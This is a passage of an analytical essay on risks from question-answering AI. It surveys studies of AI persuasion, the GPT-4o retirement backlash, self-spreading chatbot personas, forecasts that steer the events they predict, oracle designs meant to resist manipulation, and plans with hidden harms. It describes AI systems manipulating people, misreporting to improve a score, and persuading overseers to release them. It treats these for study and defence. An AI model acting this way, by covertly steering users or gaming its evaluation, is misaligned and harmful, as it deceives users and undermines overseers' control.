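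If persuasion depends on the supply of plausible facts, a machine should beat even very skilled people, because it can produce those facts faster than anyone can type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

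| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

Even after being coached against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters once the researchers held it to human message lengths and speeds. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

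This finding gives some support to an old proposal in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* to limit a confined AI to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would need much longer to manipulate anyone. Such a strict limit would remove most of the machine's usefulness, but the experiment suggests that even limiting the length of its answers would help. Developers have little incentive to do so because customers like long, quick answers.

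But listeners were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up to the debater study five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A single conversation therefore has little effect several months later, but many people consult a chatbot every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

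### Getting people to act

Moving a slider on a survey takes no effort, so several trials in 2026 measured what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults on eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. A seven-minute conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

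These results are weak evidence that changed beliefs lead to changed actions, because the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the fact-heavy approach that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures, and the gains in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

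So the second step, as the argument usually states it, is partly wrong. A model can get people to act without changing their beliefs, by pushing them to do something they already half wanted to do. I don't think this weakens the argument, because a machine that needed human help could look for people who already agreed instead of having to convert anyone.

In the debater study's final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. When participants received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

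Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied influence that people don't notice. They let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which they had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that put these titles near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Labels and a warning lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of readers reported any bias.

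Most readers had no strong reason to prefer one novel to another, and a petition takes a minute to sign. Handing over a password or mixing a dangerous chemical is a much bigger step, although human fraudsters do persuade people by text message to empty their savings. In all of these experiments, a person had told the model what to argue for, so the results show that models can influence people, but not whether a model would set out to do so.

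### The campaign for GPT-4o

There is much less evidence for the next step, in which people's actions give a system more access. Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five text role-plays and, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines. Two more recent episodes involved real chatbots and large numbers of people.

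In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says a severe backlash led OpenAI to temporarily bring GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the campaign continued. In October, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported on a new proposal by a supporter called BlueBeba, who wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights but said it could keep its data and training methods private.

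The protests kept the model available for a while, against OpenAI's original decision. If OpenAI had published the weights, as people demanded on the model's behalf, anyone with enough computing power could have run it, and nobody could have withdrawn it.

But there is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of it, and the users had reasons of their own. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found attachment to the model in about 27% of them. Other users had built their work around its habits, or objected that paying customers should be able to choose their tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified a much larger set of posts and found that 10.9% concerned collective action. People have also campaigned for cancelled television series and discontinued soft drinks, so a product can attract a campaign without planning one.

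One difference is that developers train chatbots on people's approval. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If training makes a model lovable, people will defend it even if it doesn't want to survive. Its developer will then find it harder to retire than a model nobody likes, though in this case the developer did retire it.

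### Personas that people pass on

The other episode began in the spring of 2025, when some users announced that they had "awakened" a conscious being in ChatGPT. Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) and found many that followed a similar course. The user introduced the persona online, posted its manifestos and began to write nearly everything with it. The personas referred to spirals oddly often.

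Many users then helped the personas spread. They posted "seeds", short prompts that bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Users also made "spores", longer files that let a particular persona resume later or on another company's model, and set up forums and websites. The stated purpose of some manifestos was to get into the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to such a project.

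These figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general, because Lopez went looking for such accounts. It is also hard to tell whose idea a project was when a person and a chatbot wrote the posts together. Lopez thinks the persona behaves like an agent here, more than the network underneath does. But Lopez also points out that a parasite in nature harms its host without intending anything. *Persona parasitology* similarly distinguishes what a persona intends from how well its pattern spreads. Even a persona that sincerely wants peaceful coexistence could belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively.

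A chain letter works the same way. It has no wishes, but letters with instructions to make ten copies will soon outnumber letters without them. If a few of the millions of conversations with an AI happen to produce text that people want to repost, far more people will see that text than the rest.

Lopez suspects that OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 set off the wave, since cases multiplied within days. In the 2025 persuasion study, that version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor and less accurate. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT memory of past conversations that April, and many users credited this, so the timing doesn't establish the cause. But we would expect this timing if the update had made the model better at persuading people in general.

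In both episodes, people's actions helped a model or persona to continue, but the gains were small: some months on OpenAI's servers, some files and some forums. Neither a model nor a persona obtained money, passwords or machinery. These systems gained access through people by accident and on a modest scale, and nobody has yet documented a question-answering system doing so on purpose.

### Checks, rivals and audits

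Most of the things a person would need for a catastrophe sit behind some kind of check. Banks query unusual transfers, suppliers of dangerous materials ask who is buying, and no junior officer can launch a missile alone. Suppose that a plan needs five people to agree, that each would do so with a probability of 0.2, and that they decide independently:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

This is about one chance in 3,000. The picture changes if a plan needs only one willing person out of very many. If each of a million readers has a one-in-a-million chance of acting on some piece of advice, the chance that at least one of them does is

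1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

We therefore can't judge the danger from the average effect in a persuasion experiment unless we know how many people a plan needs. The calculation with five people also assumes that they decide independently. If all five ask the same model for advice, a bias in its weights affects them all, and five people may be little more of a safeguard than one.

Consulting different models would help. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then succeed only if they all happened to tell the same one. This works best if the oracles are different, which is hard to guarantee when developers train on much the same text and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. In politics, rival campaigns can each use an AI, so some of the persuasion cancels out. The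 debater study warns that power might then pass to the companies that supply both sides, because they decide what their models will argue for.

The Oracle AI paper also recommends checking a random sample of answers, chosen only after the machine has given them, so that it can't behave well just for the test. If one answer in 300 were harmful, a thorough check of 1,000 answers would miss the problem less than 4% of the time:

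(1 − 1/300)^1,000 ≈ 0.035

But if the machine gave a single harmful answer among a million, the same check would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Random checks are good at catching problems that recur often, but they would probably miss a rare lie, even if it were decisive.

The persuasion studies paid participants to have long conversations about politics, and all of the teams that measured political persuasion doubt that many people would do so voluntarily. People's limited attention is a real obstacle for a campaigner who has to find an audience, but it may offer less protection against a question-answering system, because users come to it with a question and want to hear the answer.

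### Which catastrophes need a self-sustaining machine

Mueller's argument is strongest against the idea that machines might replace humanity altogether. A machine that outlived us would have to run and repair mines, power stations and chip factories using robots, which still fail at many ordinary tasks. Until an economy can run without people, a machine with the goal of lasting would have a strong reason to keep us alive and working.

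A system's dependence on people offers limited protection, for two reasons. First, the system could still rule the people it depends on, as kings ruled the peasants who grew their food. Second, dependence gives a system a reason to spare people only if it has the goal of continuing to exist, and the system in premise 1 has no such goal. It therefore has no motive to spare the people who maintain it, and neither does a person who uses it to do harm.

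Many other catastrophes would not require the machine to look after itself at all:

| Catastrophe | What would do the physical work | Must the machine sustain itself without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines permanently replace humanity | Mines, power stations, factories and robots | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Existing weapons and their crews | No |
| A pandemic from an engineered pathogen | A few people in a laboratory, then the pathogen itself | No |
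| Long failure of power grids or payment systems | Existing networks, running code that somebody supplied | No |
| A small group seizes power with AI advice | Officials, police and soldiers who obey the group | No, while the group maintains it |

A pathogen is the clearest exception to the rule that a global threat needs vast amounts of energy and supplies, because it gets both from the people it infects. For a nuclear war, governments have already built the weapons and paid for the fuel, so an AI would only have to contribute to a mistake or a decision that started the war.

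None of this would be easy to bring about with words, because each case needs particular people in particular places, and most of the checks described above would hinder them. But this is a different difficulty from the one Mueller describes. A system that only answers questions is very far from being able to cause a catastrophe if that means machines permanently replacing us. Google DeepMind's safety researchers use a lower threshold, significant harm to humanity, and the lack of a body rules out very little harm of that kind. Whether it happens would depend on what people did with the answers.

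In every case but the first, people could still cut the power, which seems to offer a last resort. Whether they would be willing to do so would depend on what else relied on the machine. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o despite its users' objections because it had newer models to offer them. A country whose hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one AI adviser, with no replacement ready, would find it much harder to switch that adviser off.

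## How predictions can change the events they predict

A question-answering system can change what people do without arguing for anything. If enough people trust its forecasts, they will act on them, and their actions may change the events being forecast. Even if its makers ask only for accuracy, the system can then improve its score either by learning more about what is going to happen or by giving whichever answer makes the outcome easier to predict.

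### Forecasts that people act on

A prediction is performative if it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work that followed, notes that such a prediction may make itself false or true. A warning of a traffic jam can lead drivers to take another route, which keeps the road clear. House prices can instead move towards the forecast. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), price estimates on the property website Zillow directly affect what houses sell for.

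Social scientists worried about predictions changing outcomes long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that this invalidated economic forecasts in general. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour of trouble and all try to withdraw their money.

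Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied to the pessimists in 1954. They argued that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction by choosing a number that will still be right after people have heard it. Write f(p) for the true probability of the event once the forecaster has announced the probability p. A self-consistent answer is then one for which

P(event, given answer p) = f(p) = p

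Such an answer always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the true probability jump. The true probability can't be lower than an announcement of 0 or higher than an announcement of 1, so the two must be equal for some announcement from 0 to 1.

If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no forecast that stays correct after they react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid wave exceeds one half. Suppose distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always comes without it. Then a forecast above one half makes the true chance zero, and a forecast of one half or less makes it one, so no forecast is correct.

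The 1954 proofs showed that self-consistent answers exist but not how to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that an algorithm can find them efficiently, but warns that they are not always desirable. One reason is that a question may have several self-consistent answers, and some may be much worse than others for the people involved.

### A bank that may fail

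Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Here is a similar example with simpler numbers. A system announces the probability p that a bank will fail, depositors react, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)

If the system announces a 0% chance that the bank will fail, nobody panics, and the bank still has a 5% chance of failing for other reasons. If it announces 100%, nearly everyone withdraws their money and the chance of failure is 95%. Between these forecasts, the true probability rises along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, where a slightly higher forecast causes the most additional withdrawals. Three forecasts equal the probability of failure that they produce: about 5.9%, 50% and 94.1%.

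Now suppose the developers score the system by squared error. Its loss is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if the bank survives. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster with no influence on the event gets the lowest expected loss by announcing an honest estimate. With influence, the expected loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

Boeken and colleagues use this split of the loss to explain what goes wrong. The term (p − f(p))² measures inaccuracy, and f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how unpredictable the event is, which is greatest when the chance is one half. An ordinary forecaster can't change how unpredictable the event is, so it can reduce the loss only by being accurate. When the forecast influences the event, announcing it affects both terms.

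| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.0013 | 0.0480 | 0.0493 |
| 0.059 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.941 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |
| 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.0013 | 0.0480 | 0.0493 |

The lowest expected loss comes from announcing about 0.014 or, equally, 0.986. Both numbers are wrong by nearly four percentage points. The error adds a little to the loss, but it makes depositors calmer or more frightened than the honest number would, so the outcome becomes more predictable and the total falls. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the size of the error:

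f(p) − p = f′(p)(½ − p)

The slope of f, written f′(p), measures how strongly the public reacts to a small change in the forecast. If nobody reacts, the slope is zero and an honest forecast scores best. If a higher forecast leads people to make the event more likely, the best-scoring answer understates any risk below one half and overstates any risk above it.

An error of four points might not matter much to anyone, but the bank's fate matters a great deal, and the score is the same whether the bank almost certainly survives or almost certainly fails. The scores tie because the example is symmetric, and a small change breaks the tie. Suppose panic were slightly more damaging, so that announcing certain failure made failure 98% likely instead of 95%. That announcement would then have an expected loss of 0.02, less than half the loss of the best reassuring answer, so a system that got the best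 possible score would announce certain failure and almost certainly ruin the bank.

This doesn't require a persistent goal. The system could start afresh with every question and optimize only the score for its current answer, which premise 1 allows. It also doesn't need to be hostile to banks or skilled at persuasion, as long as it has a reputation for being right.

The example is not unusual. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome does best only by being honest. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every such rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring answer is not self-consistent, even if exactly one self-consistent answer exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent, unless it expresses complete certainty. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible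 outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, out of a possible maximum of about 1.41. These worlds were very simple, with linear reactions, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of errors in practice.

### When training creates the pressure

A system can score better by steering events, but whether it learns to do so depends on how its developers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this distinction. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future data, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. A system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method gives the system no way to detect it, and revealed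 if the system would learn to act on it with enough training.

Training can reward a system for influencing events through its predictions only when its answers reach people before the event and the outcome is then used in training. If developers train the system on records of banks that failed or survived before it existed, its predictions can't change what happened to those banks, so it gets the lowest loss by giving honest estimates. The same is true of most text used in pre-training, and of reinforcement learning on forecasting questions whose answers are already settled.

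Even then, the details matter. Suppose that after each outcome the developers nudge the announced probability a small step towards what happened, which is what ordinary gradient descent on squared error does:

new p = p + 2η(y − p)

Here y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. On average, y equals f(p), so the announcement drifts towards f(p) and settles where the two are equal. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to about 0.059, and if it starts at 0.6, it climbs to about 0.941. The calculation ignores the announcement's effect on the outcome, so nothing pulls the system towards 0.014 or 0.986. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of training safer because its result is honest and no goal determines which self-consistent answer it reaches, though the starting point still largely determines whether the bank survives.

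Many forms of reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthen whichever answers scored well, whatever the reason. An announcement of 0.014 scores better on average than one of 0.059, partly because of its effect on depositors, so the method rewards that effect too. The same thing happens if developers run many versions of a system and keep those whose public forecasts turn out best.

| How the developers train the system | Where its announcement about the bank tends to end up |
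|---|---|
| On past failures, with no feedback from its own answers | No pressure to influence depositors |
| On live outcomes, with small steps towards what happened | 0.059 or 0.941, depending on where it starts |
| On live outcomes, by strengthening whichever answers scored best | 0.014 or 0.986 |

Krueger and colleagues tested the difference on very simple problems. In one, a learner had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the accurate prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would vary less in the next round and be easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to make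 the false prediction. The scoring rule was the same, but the selection step favoured learners that had made their later numbers easier to predict.

Another of their tests suggests that rewarding a system only for its present answer can fail to prevent this. A learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a whole point in the next round. The researchers set it to count only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Yet with a standard method called Q-learning, and no selection between learners, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, and the method treated that correlation as an effect of the present choice.

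They also built a simulated news service, in which readers became more interested in the topics of articles they were shown, and bored readers gradually left. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, so only the better learners exploited their influence. They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

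These experiments show that the pressure can appear without any change in what developers measure, but they give little evidence of how strong it would be in a large language model. Developers could avoid it by never letting the effects of a system's answers influence what it learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this consequence-invariant training. Even a system trained that way would affect the bank once people read its forecasts, and it would still have to give one of several self-consistent answers.

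### Better scoring rules

Even if squared error rewards steering, a different scoring rule might not. Oesterheld and colleagues found that for yes-or-no questions, with a known limit on how strongly people react, a rule can be designed to make the best-scoring answer as close to the truth as desired. But the rule must then count some errors enormously more than others. A system trained this way might be precise about probabilities near two thirds but imprecise about those near one half. The rule would still favour either the lowest or the highest self-consistent answer, which for the bank means 0.059 or 0.941. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, they proved that no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero in every such situation.

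Boeken and colleagues suggest asking the system for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In the Covid example, it could forecast that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does. For the bank, it could give the probability of failure if depositors withdraw a tenth of deposits, and the probability if they withdraw half. This works if the announcement affects the bank only through withdrawals, but depositors still have to guess how many others will withdraw.

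A system whose predictions guide decisions can also lie without being caught. In an example adapted from Boeken and colleagues, a doctor will choose whichever of two treatments the system rates higher. Treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B a quarter. If the system reports this honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely reports that A cures only a fifth, the doctor chooses B, and the expected error falls to about 0.19, because B usually fails and its results are therefore easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent this kind of misreporting, even when the system is asked a separate question about each possible response.

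One of their solutions is to reward the system according to how well things turn out for the person taking its advice. The doctor's patients would then get treatment A. But this gives the system a stake in what happens, which designers of question-answering systems usually hope to avoid.

Their other solution is to estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract that from the loss, so that only inaccuracy remains. In the bank example, all three self-consistent answers would then have a loss of zero, removing the incentive to choose 0.014 or 0.986. Estimating unpredictability takes at least two outcomes under the same conditions, but a bank usually fails only once, so the developers would need several similar banks with the same forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead describes simple rules that discourage manipulation in a model where the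 user can also audit the forecaster.

### Hiding the answer or shortening it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from much more pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, pursues reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. The paper proposes two designs that should be safe even under these assumptions.

The counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For each question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the answer goes to an automatic system that waits for the event and scores the prediction. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

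R = I × S

where I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is a proper score. The oracle has to produce its answer before it knows which will happen. Since an answer can earn a reward only if nobody sees it, influencing readers gains the oracle nothing, and its best policy is to predict what would happen if the answer stayed hidden.

Scoring only the hidden answers removes the incentive to steer, but it requires many more questions. If developers hide one answer in a hundred, they need about 100,000 questions to get a thousand scored answers. People must also do without the hidden answers, even to urgent questions. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people had read the second one's answer. And if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment in the hidden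 cases, or there will be no result to score the answer against.

The answer may also be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't. For a company that would have made 6 without any forecast, the network correctly learns to predict 6, and publishing that figure raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5:

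0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if nobody learned the answer. Once someone reads the answer, that condition is false, so the prediction no longer applies if the outcome depends on what the reader believes. The objection is right about accuracy, but the counterfactual answer can still be the one a person needs. A health minister who hears that an epidemic is 90% likely if nobody issues a warning has learned why a warning is worth issuing. The objection matters more to an investor, who needs to know what a company will earn after everyone else has read the forecast too.

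Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". People do read its answers before anyone scores them. The short list is meant to stop it from composing a message that persuades people to release it, but it doesn't protect the bank. If depositors treat the oracle's answer as certain, the bank fails 95% of the time after "yes, it will fail" and survives 95% of the time after "no". Either answer will probably be right, even though a "yes" can itself cause the bank to fail.

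Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this design is worst suited to questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. It suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The oracle's reward must also depend on one answer at a time, since a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. For the same reason, having two oracles each supply half the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers is risky unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

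### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but tries to remove the system's choice between self-consistent answers. A system that can choose between 0.059 and 0.941 has power over the bank even when both answers are honest. So Heitzig's system reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

It isn't enough to require that the true probability fall somewhere in the reported set. The set containing only 0.059 would pass, and so would the set containing only 0.941, so the system would still have to choose. The range from 0 to 1 would pass as well, but it is useless. Heitzig therefore asks for more. Somebody who hears a range may narrow it down and act on part of it, so the answer should hold up under every such reading, and it should contain no value that no reading would bring about. If f(C) now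 stands for the true probability after the system announces the set C, the condition is

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The set C must consist of exactly those probabilities that result when people act on some part of C. The parts include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the system reports that set. If the forecast does not affect the event, C contains only the ordinary single probability.

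If the system reports only intervals, then under two assumptions the reported interval runs from the baseline, which is the probability if the system says nothing, to a self-consistent answer. That answer is reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly applying f, which gives the true probability that results from announcing a number. The assumptions are that a higher announced number never lowers the true probability, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction that no single number within it would provoke.

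To apply this to the bank, we need a baseline, which f(p) alone doesn't supply. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system gives no answer. Applying f repeatedly gives

0.100 → 0.075 → 0.065 → 0.061 → 0.060 → … → 0.059

so the system reports "between 5.9% and 10%". If depositors react to the middle of that range, the true probability becomes about 6.6%, which is inside it. A counterfactual oracle would have announced 10%, and the truth would have been 7.5%.

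For a weaker bank, with a baseline of 60%, the same steps move the estimate upwards, and the system reports "between 60% and 94%". If depositors again react to the middle of the range, the true probability of failure rises to about 83%. A counterfactual oracle would have announced 60%, which would have raised the true probability only to 63%. Heitzig's rule prevents the system from choosing to ruin a bank, but its announcement can still make a bank more likely to fail.

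The answer also changes abruptly around one half. A baseline of 49% gives a range from 6% to 49%, and a baseline of 51% gives one from 51% to 94%. Heitzig considers a jump at this point correct because the depositors' own behaviour tips from calm to panic there. But a two-point error in the baseline estimate could change which range depositors see. The rest of f is hard to estimate too. Heitzig acknowledges that outcomes are only observed for the announcement the system makes, so there may be no data on how depositors would have reacted to a different one.

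People may also find vague forecasts alarming because they are vague, which would break the assumption about ranges. In an example from Heitzig, uncertainty unsettles the founder of a start-up, and without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set is a continuous range plus isolated points above it. A wider variant of the rule includes the baseline and every single self-consistent answer, and treats them all alike. For the bank with a 10% baseline, however, it gives a range from 5.9% to 94.1%, which is too wide to be of much use to depositors.

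Bengio and colleagues would let a separate program choose between self-consistent answers, using written criteria that people can inspect, such as a preference for the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. For the shaky bank, such a program could announce 5.9%. If depositors believed it, the forecast would be accurate and the bank would probably survive. Most people would prefer that outcome to the one Heitzig's rule produces. But the program would then be steering events, even if it did so openly and for a good reason. Depositors might also stop believing its forecasts if they learned that it always picks the most reassuring number, and 5.9% would then no longer be accurate.

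## How following an answer can lead to catastrophe

A forecaster can change events just by being believed. A system that supplies plans affects events more directly, because people carry the plans out. Following a plan can end badly even if premises 1 to 3 are all true. A person may follow a flawed plan in good faith, or may ask the system for help doing harm.

### Plans from a very large search

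Karnofsky's tool ranks the options and leaves the choice to a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that this is less safe than it sounds once the tool is much better at planning than its reader. Even a route planner doesn't examine every route, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a route close to the best one. For a question like how to cure a disease, there are vastly more possible plans, so the program needs some way of inventing promising ones. Its answer then depends both on the measure it maximizes and on which plans its method finds easily.

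An AI that plans better than people has to find plans they would not have thought of, and people often find such plans hard to judge. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, but the full reason for it is a tree of billions of possible continuations. In the other, an oracle recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but humans may be unable to verify its explanation.

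The system doesn't have to deceive anyone for this to go wrong. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 scores higher than any ordinary plan because of something the measure fails to count, such as a drug that clears an infection quickly but damages the heart twenty years later. The chance that a search through n plans comes across at least one of these is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans would be catastrophic but score higher than any safe plan on the measure used to rank them. The chance that a random sample includes at least one such plan is about 0.1% for ten plans and over 99.99% for 100,000, and a search that finds one will rank it first. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and a better measure would make such plans rarer. But if the measure stays the same, a more powerful search is more likely to find its weak points. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*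 applies the same reasoning to an honest oracle that only lists plans, and argues that the difficulty lies in how the oracle chooses them.

Karnofsky replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that the program would display a plan and also answer questions about the plan's likely effects. If the plan looked destructive, the developers would adjust the program and run it again. They would act on a plan only once it looked safe, and automate more of the process only after many good results. The routines that print the plan and answer questions would follow fixed procedures and would not maximize anything, so they would have no tendency to make a plan look better than it was.

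This would catch many mistakes. A route that crosses a lake looks wrong on a map, and a reader who can see the runner-up and its score can ask why it came second. But this works only if people can recognise a bad plan from its description.

### What a summary leaves out

Yudkowsky doubted that a program could describe a plan's effects properly without knowing which effects people care about. In one of his examples, a plan frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A program that attached no value to music might not mention this. If it listed every effect instead, the list would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

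The example is dated, since any current chatbot can tell you that people would mind losing their music. But language models often contain information that they don't output unless asked, as their associations with abstract nouns suggested. Karnofsky's question-answering routine would help, but only with effects the reader thinks to ask about.

Stuart Armstrong, who did some of the early research on oracles, argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a dangerous plan could be hard to recognize in a list of an AI's suggestions. A plan to end human suffering by killing everyone wouldn't be labeled that way. It would probably look like a series of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, run a certain program and email a certain politician. Readers would have to rely on a summary of each plan, so safety would depend on the criteria for a good summary.

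Armstrong found problems with both of the obvious criteria for a good summary. If a summary counts as good when people later agree that it was, the best-scoring plan might be one that alters people so that they agree. If designers write an objective list of what a summary must cover, they may forget something, such as people's freedom to run their own lives, and the plans may sacrifice it without the reader noticing. Designers also can't choose the criteria by comparing sample summaries, because they can't tell which summary is faithful unless they already know what the plan would do. They could practise on small problems and spot-check the rest, but Armstrong thought this would provide little security.

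Commenters on the post pointed out that the danger depends largely on what the tool's measure covers. If it ranks plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out, not by how readers will react to the list, nothing in the ranking favours a misleading summary. If it takes readers' reactions into account, the wording of the summary becomes part of the plan. Language models are somewhere in between, since their training on human approval resembles Armstrong's first criterion, except that the raters judge immediately. Such training could favour a summary that plays down an awkward side effect.

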